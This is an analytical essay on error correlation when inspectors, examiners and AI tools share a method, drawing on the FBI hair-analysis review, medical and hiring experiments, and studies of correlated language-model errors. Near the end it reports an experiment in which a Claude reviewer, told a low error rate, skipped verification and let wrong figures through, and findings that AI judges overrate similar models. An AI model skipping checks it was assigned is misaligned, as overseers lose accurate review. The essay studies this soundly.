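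The reply about exclusion depends on a fixed number of jobs, but inspection has no fixed number of violations to find. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score, an applicant would have a better chance with many algorithms than with one. They set that case aside because it would mean that variety creates jobs. Inspection resembles the case they set aside, because an agency can act on every violation it recognises. When a tool wrongly clears a cannery, no other cannery's violation is found in its place. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar concession about film awards, which could all go to the same actor, and leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

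Choosing which plants to visit is closer to hiring. An agency with enough inspectors for 1,000 visits will make 1,000 visits whichever tool ranks the plants. But a system that always picks what looks best learns nothing about what it passes over, an objection that Hedden and Raghavan call "perhaps the most compelling". In their simulation, people arrive one after another and choose between two options with unknown payoffs, always taking the one with the better record so far. A good option with unlucky early results may never be tried again. This happened less often when people belonged to separate groups that could not see one another's records, because bad luck in one group did not deter the others. Likewise, if a shared tool wrongly rates a plant as safe, inspectors may not visit it and so find no evidence against the rating. The remedy is to try some low-ranked options on purpose, as large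 online platforms already do.

The strongest support for common tools comes from a brief remark about bias by Hedden and Raghavan. They suggest that monoculture might make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because every outcome can be traced to one algorithm's ranking. With many algorithms, outcomes depend on all the rankings and on the order in which firms hire. Hedden and Raghavan do not measure this effect, but the Los Angeles researchers ran a test of the kind it implies. They replaced the defendants' names in 155 case files with names typical of four racial groups and both genders, and ran the assistant on each file eight times. Its accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. Nobody could test a court attorney this way, because the attorney would soon recognise the file.

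### Packaging many algorithms into one

Hedden and Raghavan grant that several independent rankings contain more information than one, so employers who each use their own can collectively make better hires. They think the advantage is smaller in practice than in the models, because real decision-makers often make similar mistakes. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive applicants and underrate those with foreign accents. Competition also helps correct shared mistakes, since an employer can profit by finding good people whom everyone else's algorithm overlooks. Inspectorates lack that incentive, because no rival agency profits by finding the violations they miss.

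Their main answer is to combine the different algorithms into one *ensemble*, for instance by averaging their scores. They simulated 1,000 applicants whom each firm could assess only imperfectly. Firms using the ensemble hired the best people, firms using separate algorithms did almost as well, and firms sharing a single ordinary algorithm did worst. The ensemble had the advantage of using every firm's estimate in every decision, whereas a firm on its own used only one.

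Averaging may not be the best rule for examiners, who usually care more about a missed violation than a false alarm. Suppose three tools each miss 10% of violations, independently of one another. A majority vote among them misses 2.8%, already below the 4.7% limit, and flagging a file whenever at least one tool flags it misses only 0.1%. However, if each tool also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 clean files, again independently, flagging a file on the result of any one tool gives the agency about 1,355 false alarms to review, compared with 475 from a single tool.

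Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could build a full ensemble in practice. Including the judgement of hiring managers would require asking each of them about the applicants, which would leave little point in having an algorithm. Combining algorithms that use different information, such as a personality test and a social media profile, may also cost more than the extra accuracy is worth. An inspectorate could buy three tools much more easily than collect three examiners' views on every file.

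Those three tools might still share a gap if they learned from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how to get several accurate models from one dataset without all of them failing on the same person. Sometimes a failure comes from random choices made during training, and retraining with new ones can produce a model that gets the case right. But if the dataset contains no examples of a rare kind of case, every model trained on it may fail on that kind. If one file in 1,000 is of this kind, a random dataset of 1,000 files will contain none of them about 37% of the time, and a dataset of 3,000 files about 5% of the time. The paper proves that, in the worst case, there is no substitute for the additional data. An ensemble trained on an agency's past findings could therefore miss whatever the agency's inspectors had always missed.

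### The FBI's hair examiners

Examiners can also share a blind spot without any software. For decades, FBI examiners used microscopes to compare more than 20 features of hairs from crime scenes and hairs from suspects. Nobody knew how many other people's hair would have looked as similar, so an examiner could properly say only that the suspect might be the source.

NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) reports that 26 of 28 FBI hair examiners had made erroneous statements in testimony or reports. These were early results of a review by NACDL, the US association of criminal defense lawyers, with the FBI, the Justice Department and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. The errors appeared in 257 of the 268 trials in which examiners had testified against a defendant. Some examiners told juries that a hair came from one particular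 person, while others made up probabilities or cited their long experience as if it were a statistic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI admits it gave flawed hair-analysis testimony in hundreds of trials* (2015), the overstatements favored prosecutors and went on for more than two decades before 2000.

The proportion hardly changed as the review went on. By 2018 it had found errors in 450 of 484 transcripts (93%), according to Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023) in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*. They stress that "error" means an overstatement. The hair may still have been the defendant's, and the defendant may have been guilty.

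The FBI had many chances to notice. Cole and colleagues describe a symposium it hosted in 1985, where specialists discussed at length what a hair examiner could justifiably report, but the FBI adopted no formal guidance afterwards. In 1991, someone complained that an examiner had spoken of a "perfect match", and the laboratory's managers advised against the phrase. In 1995, another examiner tried to use the word "match" at O. J. Simpson's televised trial, and the judge forbade it.

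When an investigation came, it concentrated on individuals. In 1994 Frederic Whitehurst, an FBI scientist, complained about the laboratory, mainly its work on explosives. The resulting inquiry looked at one hair examiner, Michael Malone, and not at the whole hair unit, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *An Assessment of the 1996 Department of Justice Task Force Review* (2014). A task force then spent eight years on the cases of 13 criticised examiners from across the laboratory. This approach suits an institution with a few bad examiners, but it could not show that Malone's colleagues were making the same kind of overstatement.

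DNA testing, which does not depend on the microscope, eventually exposed the shared error. It cleared three men who had served long sentences. The Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony* (2015) notes that a different FBI examiner had testified in each case, so one bad examiner could no longer explain the problem. The pressure to act came from outside the laboratory. Contexts' *Microscopic Hair Comparison and the Sociology of Science* says the joint review began only after the Washington Post had reported on three such convictions.

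Defenders of common tools can fairly point out that these examiners made the same kinds of errors without any such tool. The examiners also overstated their findings more often in court. The review found errors in about half of the written reports it examined and in 93% of the testimony, and Cole and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference is the pressure to win at trial. A program would not give a stronger answer because a prosecutor wanted one, although an examiner might still exaggerate the answer. The program's results would also be easier to recheck. The joint review began in 2012 and had covered only about 500 of nearly 3,000 cases by March 2015, partly because reviewers had to track down old transcripts. An agency that had kept the files and the program could run a corrected version on all its old cases.

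The critics can point to how long the error lasted. It occurred in almost every trial, so a careful reading of a dozen transcripts in any year would probably have revealed it. Yet the FBI did not correct it for years, and an error that 26 of 28 examiners made could easily pass for normal practice. The FBI also taught several hundred state and local examiners in two-week courses that used some of the same flawed language. Yet Cole and colleagues found overstated testimony from state and local examiners in only 39% of the exoneration cases they studied. Differences in the kinds of cases compared may explain some of the gap from the FBI's 93%, but the habit seems to have weakened as it spread. If the FBI had distributed software instead of running a course, every laboratory would have received the same fault in full.

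### Someone has to look

A common tool is easy to test. If it consistently misses a particular 10% of violations, there is about a 96% chance that a random set of 30 known violations will include at least one of them. One miss would not show the agency everything the tool overlooks, but it would be a reason to search for more. Testing 200 unaided examiners on the same set would take 6,000 readings, and the agency would have to repeat the tests as examiners tired, learned or left.

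The test works only if the agency learned about those 30 violations without the tool's help. Suppose it takes them from its own recent findings instead. In the two-reader example, readers with the tool find about 458 of the 500 violations, and only about eight of these are in the blind class. The tool would then appear to catch 98% of violations instead of 90%, and a set of 30 would have only about a 40% chance of including one the tool misses.

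The agency also has to find the fault reasonably soon. If the 500 violations in the example are one year's worth, the tool lets through about 42 a year, compared with 20 without it, and hardly any once someone has removed the blind class. Over ten years, the agency misses fewer violations with the tool if it makes a complete repair within about four years and eight months and the repair creates no new blind class. Errors can last much longer than that, as they did when the FBI's hair examiners overstated their evidence for more than 20 years.

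Ground truth does little good if nobody draws the right conclusion from it. In *Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs*, Houck and Budowle (2002) compared microscope results with DNA tests for hairs that had reached the FBI laboratory between 1996 and 2000. The microscope had linked a hair to a person in 80 cases, and DNA ruled that person out in nine of them. This was enough to show that a microscopic match could not identify anyone, but Houck and Budowle presented their results as showing how useful the microscope was, particularly in combination with DNA. The FBI did not begin its joint review of past testimony until ten years later.

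## Do examiners who share a tool make the same mistakes?

The two-reader example assumes that each examiner accepts 90% of the tool's wrong all-clears. That figure is invented, and much of the dispute depends on the real one. But even the real figure would not be enough to predict how a group performs. Two examiners who each accept half of the tool's mistakes might accept the same half, so that neither catches what the other misses, or they might accept different halves and catch nearly everything between them. An agency would also have to compare the pair with the same two people working without the tool, because they may already share many errors.

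Most experiments measure only how often people follow wrong advice. A few also record whether people make mistakes on the same cases, and whether the group then does worse.

### Beginners reading lung scans

In the most direct test, *Tool and tutor?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues taught 576 medical trainees at a teaching hospital in China to tell malignant from benign lung nodules on CT scans. In the first of two experiments, 336 trainees heard a one-hour lecture, took a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, and then diagnosed 30 new scans. The researchers randomly assigned 84 trainees each to have AI assistance in the workshop, during the diagnoses, in both or in neither. The AI outlined the nodule, estimated the probability that it was malignant and listed seven measurements. Surgery had confirmed cancer in half of the 30 scans, and the benign nodules in the other half had not changed significantly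 in three years. The AI classified 25 of the 30 correctly.

He and colleagues then formed every possible committee of three within each group and took each committee's majority diagnosis. They compared its accuracy with the accuracy the same three people would have achieved if their errors had been unrelated. The difference is the accuracy a committee loses because its members tend to err on the same cases.

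| AI assistance | One trainee | Majority of three | Three with unrelated errors | Cancers the majority missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 17.5% |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 23.0% |
| During diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 21.6% |
| In both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 9.1% |

Committees without AI fell 5.1 percentage points short of the result expected if their members' errors were unrelated. The shortfall shrank to 2.3 points with AI during diagnosis and 2.0 points with AI in both phases, but grew slightly to 6.4 points with AI in the workshop alone.

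In these results, trainees who shared the tool had fewer errors in common than trainees without it. The unaided trainees' errors were far from independent, since they had all heard the same lecture and they misread the same difficult scans. When a trainee without AI got a scan wrong, an average of 47 of the other 83 in the group had got it wrong too. Among trainees with AI during diagnosis, the figure was 26. Part of that drop reflects fewer errors. If each group's errors had been spread over the scans at random, the figures would have been about 27 and 20. The unaided trainees therefore shared nearly 1.8 times as many errors as chance would produce, and those with AI about 1.3 times as many.

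The trainees were also selective about the AI's advice. Those who had it only during diagnosis agreed with 77% of its correct classifications and a third of its wrong ones, though some of them would have made those mistakes without it. Overall, this group agreed with the AI about 70% of the time and was right 75.5% of the time, so it met Estlund's condition for voters who follow a leader, which the examiners in the two-reader example fail. Trainees who had the AI in both phases were slightly less accurate on average (81.3%) than the AI alone (83.3%). But the majority vote of three such trainees was right 88.8% of the time, which suggests that they corrected some of the AI's mistakes.

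With AI during diagnosis only, committees wrongly flagged 13.2% of the benign scans, down from 41.5% without AI, but they missed more of the cancers. An agency that cares mainly about missed violations would have been worse off with this arrangement, even though overall accuracy rose. Shared errors do not explain the additional misses. Individual trainees missed 29% of the cancers with AI and 21% without. If all the trainees in a group had been equally good and their misses unrelated, committees would have missed about 21% with AI and 12% without. Committees actually missed 21.6% and 17.5%, so the trainees with AI missed cancers almost independently of one another, but each of them missed more.

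In the second experiment, with 240 other trainees, one group used AI for the first 15 scans but not for the last 15. On the last 15, its committees fell 2.6 points short of independence and missed 6.9% of the cancers, while committees that had never had AI fell 5.2 points short and missed 19.1%. A third group saw a simpler version of the AI's output in the workshop and then worked unaided. Its members were more accurate than trainees who had never had AI, but its committees fell 5.8 points short of independence.

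In both experiments, using AI only in the workshop improved individual trainees' performance but made their errors slightly more dependent on one another. He and colleagues suggest that the workshop taught everyone to approach scans in the same way, while advice on a live case gave each trainee something to check their own judgement against. They did not measure the trainees' reasoning directly.

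How much of this applies to an inspectorate depends on how the tool presents a case. The trainees saw the CT scan beside the AI's estimate and had to look at the scan to reach a diagnosis, whereas Elsa's users may see only what it retrieves. The trainees also knew that the AI could be wrong, and the best 3% won a prize of about $29. They were beginners, and experienced examiners who start with fewer shared errors would gain less from a tool and could lose more independence. The AI made only five mistakes, too few to show how people behave when a tool misses a large class of cases. Half the scans showed cancer, whereas violations are usually much rarer.

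### Second readers and the opinion in front of them

The trainees worked separately, but a second reviewer can often see what the first one decided, so their decisions can be linked even without a shared tool. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, measured this effect in north-east Scotland, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and a third settles disagreements. The second reader starts without the first reader's opinion but can choose to look at it. In 83,265 examinations by 11 readers, second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were, and less often with those who were less experienced.

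Pairs who agreed more did not find significantly fewer cancers, and de Vries and colleagues report no adverse effect on the service. However, they counted only cancers found by screening. A cancer that both readers missed would show up later if a doctor diagnosed it between screenings, but the study left out those cases because each pair would have had too few to analyse. The harm that critics of shared deference worry about would mostly have been in those cases. Pairs who agreed more also sent fewer disputed cases to the third reader. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a pair at 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 than a pair at 0.4.

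Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested what happens when AI replaces the first reader. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers and saw boxes that either a commercial AI tool or one of five other radiologists had drawn around suspicious areas. They could accept a box, dismiss it or add their own. The researchers chose each case's first reader at random, and also randomized whether they told the second reader who it was.

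The final decision was right for 80.8% of breasts when the AI had read first and 85.0% when a radiologist had, even though the second readers corrected the AI more than they corrected their colleagues. The AI alone was right on only 74.0% of breasts, mainly because it raised many false alarms, while the first radiologists averaged 84.5%. The second readers improved on the AI by nearly seven percentage points and on their colleagues by half a point. When Sossavi and colleagues compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made the first reading.

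Most of this extra scrutiny went to the AI's false alarms. The second readers corrected 63% of the false alarms over large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those over harmless masses. The AI's mistakes about masses would usually have gone uncorrected whichever radiologist read second.

The study's figures for cancers that the first reader missed are more relevant to missed violations, though they combine AI and human first readers. When the first reader found a cancer, the second missed it in 13 of 316 readings, or 4%. When the first reader missed a cancer, the second also missed it in 32 of 52 readings, or 62%. If the two readers' misses had been unrelated, both would have missed the same cancer about six times instead of 32. Some of those cancers were probably hard for anyone to see, so the first reader's influence cannot explain the whole difference. Even so, 62% is well below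 the 92% of blind-class violations that each examiner misses in the two-reader example.

The 13 cancers that second readers dismissed are evidence of the opposite problem. The AI had flagged all of them, and no second reader dismissed a cancer that a colleague had found.

Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had read first, and in 13.6% when they did not. They were also unusually well prepared, having practised on ten cases and read a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures. The study's high proportion of cancers may have kept them more alert than readers in ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. The research team included Hera-MI, the company that makes the tool.

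### Giving the tool too little weight

People outside medicine also often dismiss correct warnings. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed how 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. Assistance raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. Yet Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's information only a little over a quarter of the weight a perfectly rational person would have. GPT-4o alone was more accurate than the people it was helping.

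Low trust can be useful when the person and the tool rely on the same evidence. Kong and colleagues model each of them as having a set of clues and define *overlap* as the share of the tool's clues that the person already has. Someone who ignores the overlap counts those clues twice. Suppose an examiner using only their own clues is right 84.1% of the time, and the tool has half of those clues and no others, so its opinion adds no information. In the model, an examiner who treats that opinion as separate evidence and gives it full weight is right only 82.9% of the time. Giving it less weight would reduce the loss. The same applies when an inspector and a tool both rely on the same temperature log.

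In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for AI's influence on the whole community of forecasters at Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for forecasts on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By Kish's formula, three forecasters with errors this correlated are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

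Spiro's measure of error probably exaggerates the similarity. An error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two people who gave every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would both be off by half, in the same direction, every time. Their errors would have a correlation of 1, although neither had made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 correlation must come from events that nobody could have predicted.

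To see whether people had absorbed the models' errors, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but they also moved toward the truth, as forecasts usually do when news comes in. After Spiro adjusted for the movement toward the truth, the community's forecasts moved only about 0.2 percentage points closer to the models' for every ten points between them, and this effect was not statistically significant.

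The lack of a clear effect is weak evidence that there is none. Spiro calculates that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, and that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. The later forecasts were made just after 1 February 2023, when few people can have been using ChatGPT routinely, and Spiro compared them with answers from newer models that nobody could have consulted then. These forecasters also had little reason to defer to a model, because they were more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model.

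Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models were too ready to predict that something would happen. Across five subjects, the two patterns were already similar before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro's plausible explanation is that the models learned from the same writing that had shaped the forecasters' views, though five subjects are too few to prove much. If an inspectorate's tool had picked up its blind class from old case files that had also shaped its examiners' views, the examiners would agree with its mistakes without deferring to it, and taking the tool away would not restore their independence.

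### Following advice that fits

Researchers in public administration have long doubted that officials simply obey algorithms. They describe *selective adherence*, in which officials follow advice when it matches what they already believe, including their beliefs about a social group. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) reports an experiment with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference.

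That finding seems to favor the defenders of shared tools mainly when officers have different intuitions. Officers who reject advice they think is wrong should catch some of the tool's errors, and those with different intuitions should catch different ones. But colleagues often have the same intuitions, and then following advice selectively can align their errors more closely than following it at random would.

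The two-reader example shows by how much. Suppose each examiner now accepts only half of the wrong all-clears on the 50 blind-class files and reads the other half properly, missing 20% of those violations as before. Suppose also that half of the 50 files concern family-run canneries. If the examiners choose at random which all-clears to accept, 18 of the 50 violations get past both. If both trust family firms, accepting every all-clear for those firms and checking all the others, 26 get past both, 25 of them at family firms. If one examiner trusts only family firms and the other trusts only large companies, 10 get past both. Every examiner in these three cases follows the tool's wrong advice half the time, so an experiment that reported only that rate would not show the difference between them.

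The largest experiment on professionals, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well in an earlier task. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "generic" model that took gender and nationality into account or a "fair" one that did not. The generic model strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

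The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the generic model pulled decisions toward its own discrimination, and that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. Before they saw any applicants, 51% of participants said they preferred men and 60% said they preferred Germans, but German and Italian participants each tended to prefer their own nationality. In an office staffed entirely by Germans, most people's overrides would therefore lean the same way. On a panel drawn from both countries, some of those preferences would cancel out.

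The Commission's accounts of the experiment differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one, and warned that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. Both can be true, since the overseers may have followed each system equally often but rarely. If they mostly ignored the advice, many of the errors they shared would have come from preferences they already held before the experiment.

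Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers in Greece saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. The researchers told some teachers that another teacher had given the grade and others that an AI system had. Teachers corrected overly generous grades about as often in both cases, but they corrected overly harsh grades much less often when they believed the grades came from AI. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests that people take strictness in a machine as a sign of competence. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

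If examiners behaved like these teachers, a tool that made random errors in both directions would produce skewed findings, because examiners would correct its harsh mistakes less often than its generous ones. But they would trust a wrong all-clear from a tool no more than one from a colleague. The French radiologists, by contrast, were more suspicious of an AI's false alarms than of a colleague's. This may be because they knew how accurate their tool was and where it usually failed, while the teachers knew only that the grade came from AI. Neither experiment tested that explanation.

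### Rules that rely on people to check

Many governments have written rules that depend on human oversight. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that agencies can easily satisfy the first kind by having a person rubber-stamp the decisions, and that none of the last seven defines "meaningful" involvement.

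Green's larger objection is that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they really were. American judges frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and Green cites evidence that they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Both groups erred mostly in one direction, the police by accepting too much and the judges by rejecting too much. Green also gives a more encouraging example, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

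The lung-scan trainees and the law students who reviewed default judgments also did better than Green's review would suggest, though only in short sessions. Green would require agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. By that standard, the FDA would need to support its assurance that staff verify Elsa's output by measuring how often they do so and what they catch.

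### When a better tool ends the checking

Staff may also have a sensible reason to stop checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who wants to spend as little time as possible on an AI's drafts, including the time that undetected errors will cost someone later. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above

κ / (c − R),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R is the time needed to fix it, and c is what it costs later if nobody finds it. If finding an error takes five minutes, fixing it takes ten and missing it costs ten hours, the threshold is 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above the threshold, the worker checks for longer the worse the AI is, and lets the same 0.85% of drafts through with an error whatever the AI's error rate. Below it, the worker checks nothing and lets every error through.

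Lijo's worker is alone, but the threshold matters more when many examiners share a tool, because examiners who are told the same error rate and face the same stakes will stop checking at the same point. Suppose two examiners both read every file, and each applies the rule as if nobody else were checking. With a tool that is wrong on 2% of files, each misses about 42% of the errors, and if their misses are independent, errors remain in about 0.36% of files. With a better tool that is wrong on only 0.5%, neither examiner looks for errors, which saves a great deal of time but leaves errors in 0.5% of files, more than with the worse tool.

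Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers, so the results do not show what people would do. The reviewer, a Claude model, received short financial briefs containing nine figures and could look up each figure in the company's accounts. Its instructions set a price for each lookup and for each error that reached the client. In the main test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, no errors got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. An instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

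The error got through only when the reviewer never looked up a figure that exposed it. If the FDA's AI agents take on "review validation", the error rate in their instructions might matter more than their skill.

A stated error rate can also be accurate and still mislead, because it averages over all files. A tool that gets one kind of file wrong every time and makes no other errors has an error rate of 0.1% if that kind makes up one file in 1,000. Lijo calculates that an agency would need 352 audited drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.85%. About 70% of random samples of that size would contain no files of the kind the tool gets wrong. Examiners who relied on such an audit would correctly believe that the tool seldom errs, but they would all stop checking the files it always gets wrong.

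## Would tools from different suppliers fail on different cases?

An agency that doubts its shared tool could buy a second one from another company and give each of its two readers a different tool. If the tools were blind to different classes of cases, each reader would usually catch what the other's tool had wrongly cleared. Combining several tools into an ensemble relies on the same assumption.

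Engineers tested a similar idea on ordinary software in the 1980s. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write a program from the same specification, and a voting system runs every version and accepts the majority's output. The method relies on independently written versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 versions of one program that programmers at two universities wrote from the same specification. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that each version was extremely reliable, but several failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment, and its designers replied that the critics had misdescribed it.

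AI companies probably have more in common than those programmers did, because they train their models on much of the same public text. If that text contains no examples of a rare kind of case, every model may fail on it, as Cohen and colleagues showed for models trained on one dataset. The three forecasting models whose errors had a correlation of 0.77 came from three different companies.

### The same wrong answer

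*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On HELM, a public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

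Coming from the same company made surprisingly little difference to how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. After allowing for the models' accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that it raised the rate by about two percentage points on HELM and seven on the other leaderboard. Accuracy had a clearer effect on HELM, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with an average model about five points more often when both were wrong. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

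These figures do not show how many violations two tools would both miss. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how often both models are wrong when at least one is wrong from how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues' main figure measures only the second. If a tool can only mark a batch "safe" or "suspect", two tools that are both wrong always agree, so the escape rate depends on how often they are wrong together. The 60% figure matters more for written findings, where two different wrong answers would alert a supervisor to a problem.

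Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that covers both kinds of similarity and corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two very good models agree on most questions simply by being right. Their measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on a little over 1%, for an expected agreement of about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, they score about 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, instead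 of only the option it picks.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges favor models similar to themselves. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistakes. An agency that uses one AI tool to check another could therefore overestimate the accuracy of the tool being checked, even if the tool doing the checking is better.

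### Hard cases make reviewers look alike

Two reviewers who have nothing in common except their cases can still miss the same violations. Suppose an agency has 100 violations, 80 easy to spot and 20 hard to spot. Each reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, for a total of 20 misses each. Among the easy violations, and likewise among the hard ones, one reviewer's misses are unrelated to the other's.

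If the agency knew only that each reviewer misses 20% of violations, it would expect both to miss the same four (20% of 20%). In fact, both miss the same 13 or so, nearly all of them hard. Their misses have a correlation of 0.56, although neither reviewer has influenced the other and their training may have been entirely different.

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of individual questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a statistical model from educational testing, which gives each question a difficulty and each AI model an ability. The reanalysis treated every answer option as a separate item, so it could also allow for wrong options that AI models commonly choose. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models on HELM even seemed to agree slightly less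 than expected.

Jo and colleagues do not conclude that the models are independent, because their method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations almost vanished, but they reappeared when models from other companies were added. The researchers also prove that a flexible enough account of the questions and models can explain away any pattern of shared errors. The results were clearer on the second leaderboard, which includes a wider range of models. Those models clustered more by developer and model family than by skill, which suggests that some of their similarity is real.

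Kohli could measure each item's difficulty without relying on the models, because 100 people had labelled it. All nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Variation in how much the human labellers disagreed explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall from independent voting, or 14% on a finer scale. Most of the judges' shared errors on that task therefore seem to have a cause other than the items being hard for people too.

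Some shared "errors" are mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models apparently got wrong. All 37 chose the same answer to one question, and 36 agreed on each of six others. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. As models improve, faulty questions make up a larger share of their remaining errors, which could partly explain why stronger models look more alike.

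A violation that both tools miss does the same damage whether it was hard to find or the tools were alike, but the cause affects what the agency should do. If nobody could find the violation in the file, a third reader of the file would not help. If people can find it but language models cannot, buying another language model may be a poor use of money.

### A different supplier or a different method?

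Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how changing supplier affects shared errors. They took 15 models from five families, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. In their main tests, they read each model's verdict with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

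Errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. But two models from different families accepted the same false claim only slightly less often than two from the same family (8.9% of claims versus 9.8%). With another type of probe, mixing families did not help, as the rates were 8.9% for different families and 8.4% for the same family. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. On average, disagreement between the two models exposed about two-fifths of the more accurate model's errors.

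The benefit is small because the correlation is only part of what determines how often two tools fail together. If the tools miss shares *p* and *q* of violations, and their misses have a correlation of *r*, both miss a share equal to

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

If each tool missed 10% of violations, Gorbett and colleagues' correlations imply that two tools from the same family would miss about 4.2% of violations in common, and two from different families about 3.3%. But if the tool from the other family missed 15%, the shared misses would rise to about 4.3%, so its higher miss rate would cancel the benefit of the lower correlation.

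Kohli's panel gives even less reason to choose tools by supplier. The three most similar pairs of judges all came from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most alike at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven companies reduced the panel's effective number from 2.2 to 1.9. Changing the wording of the instructions had almost no effect, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

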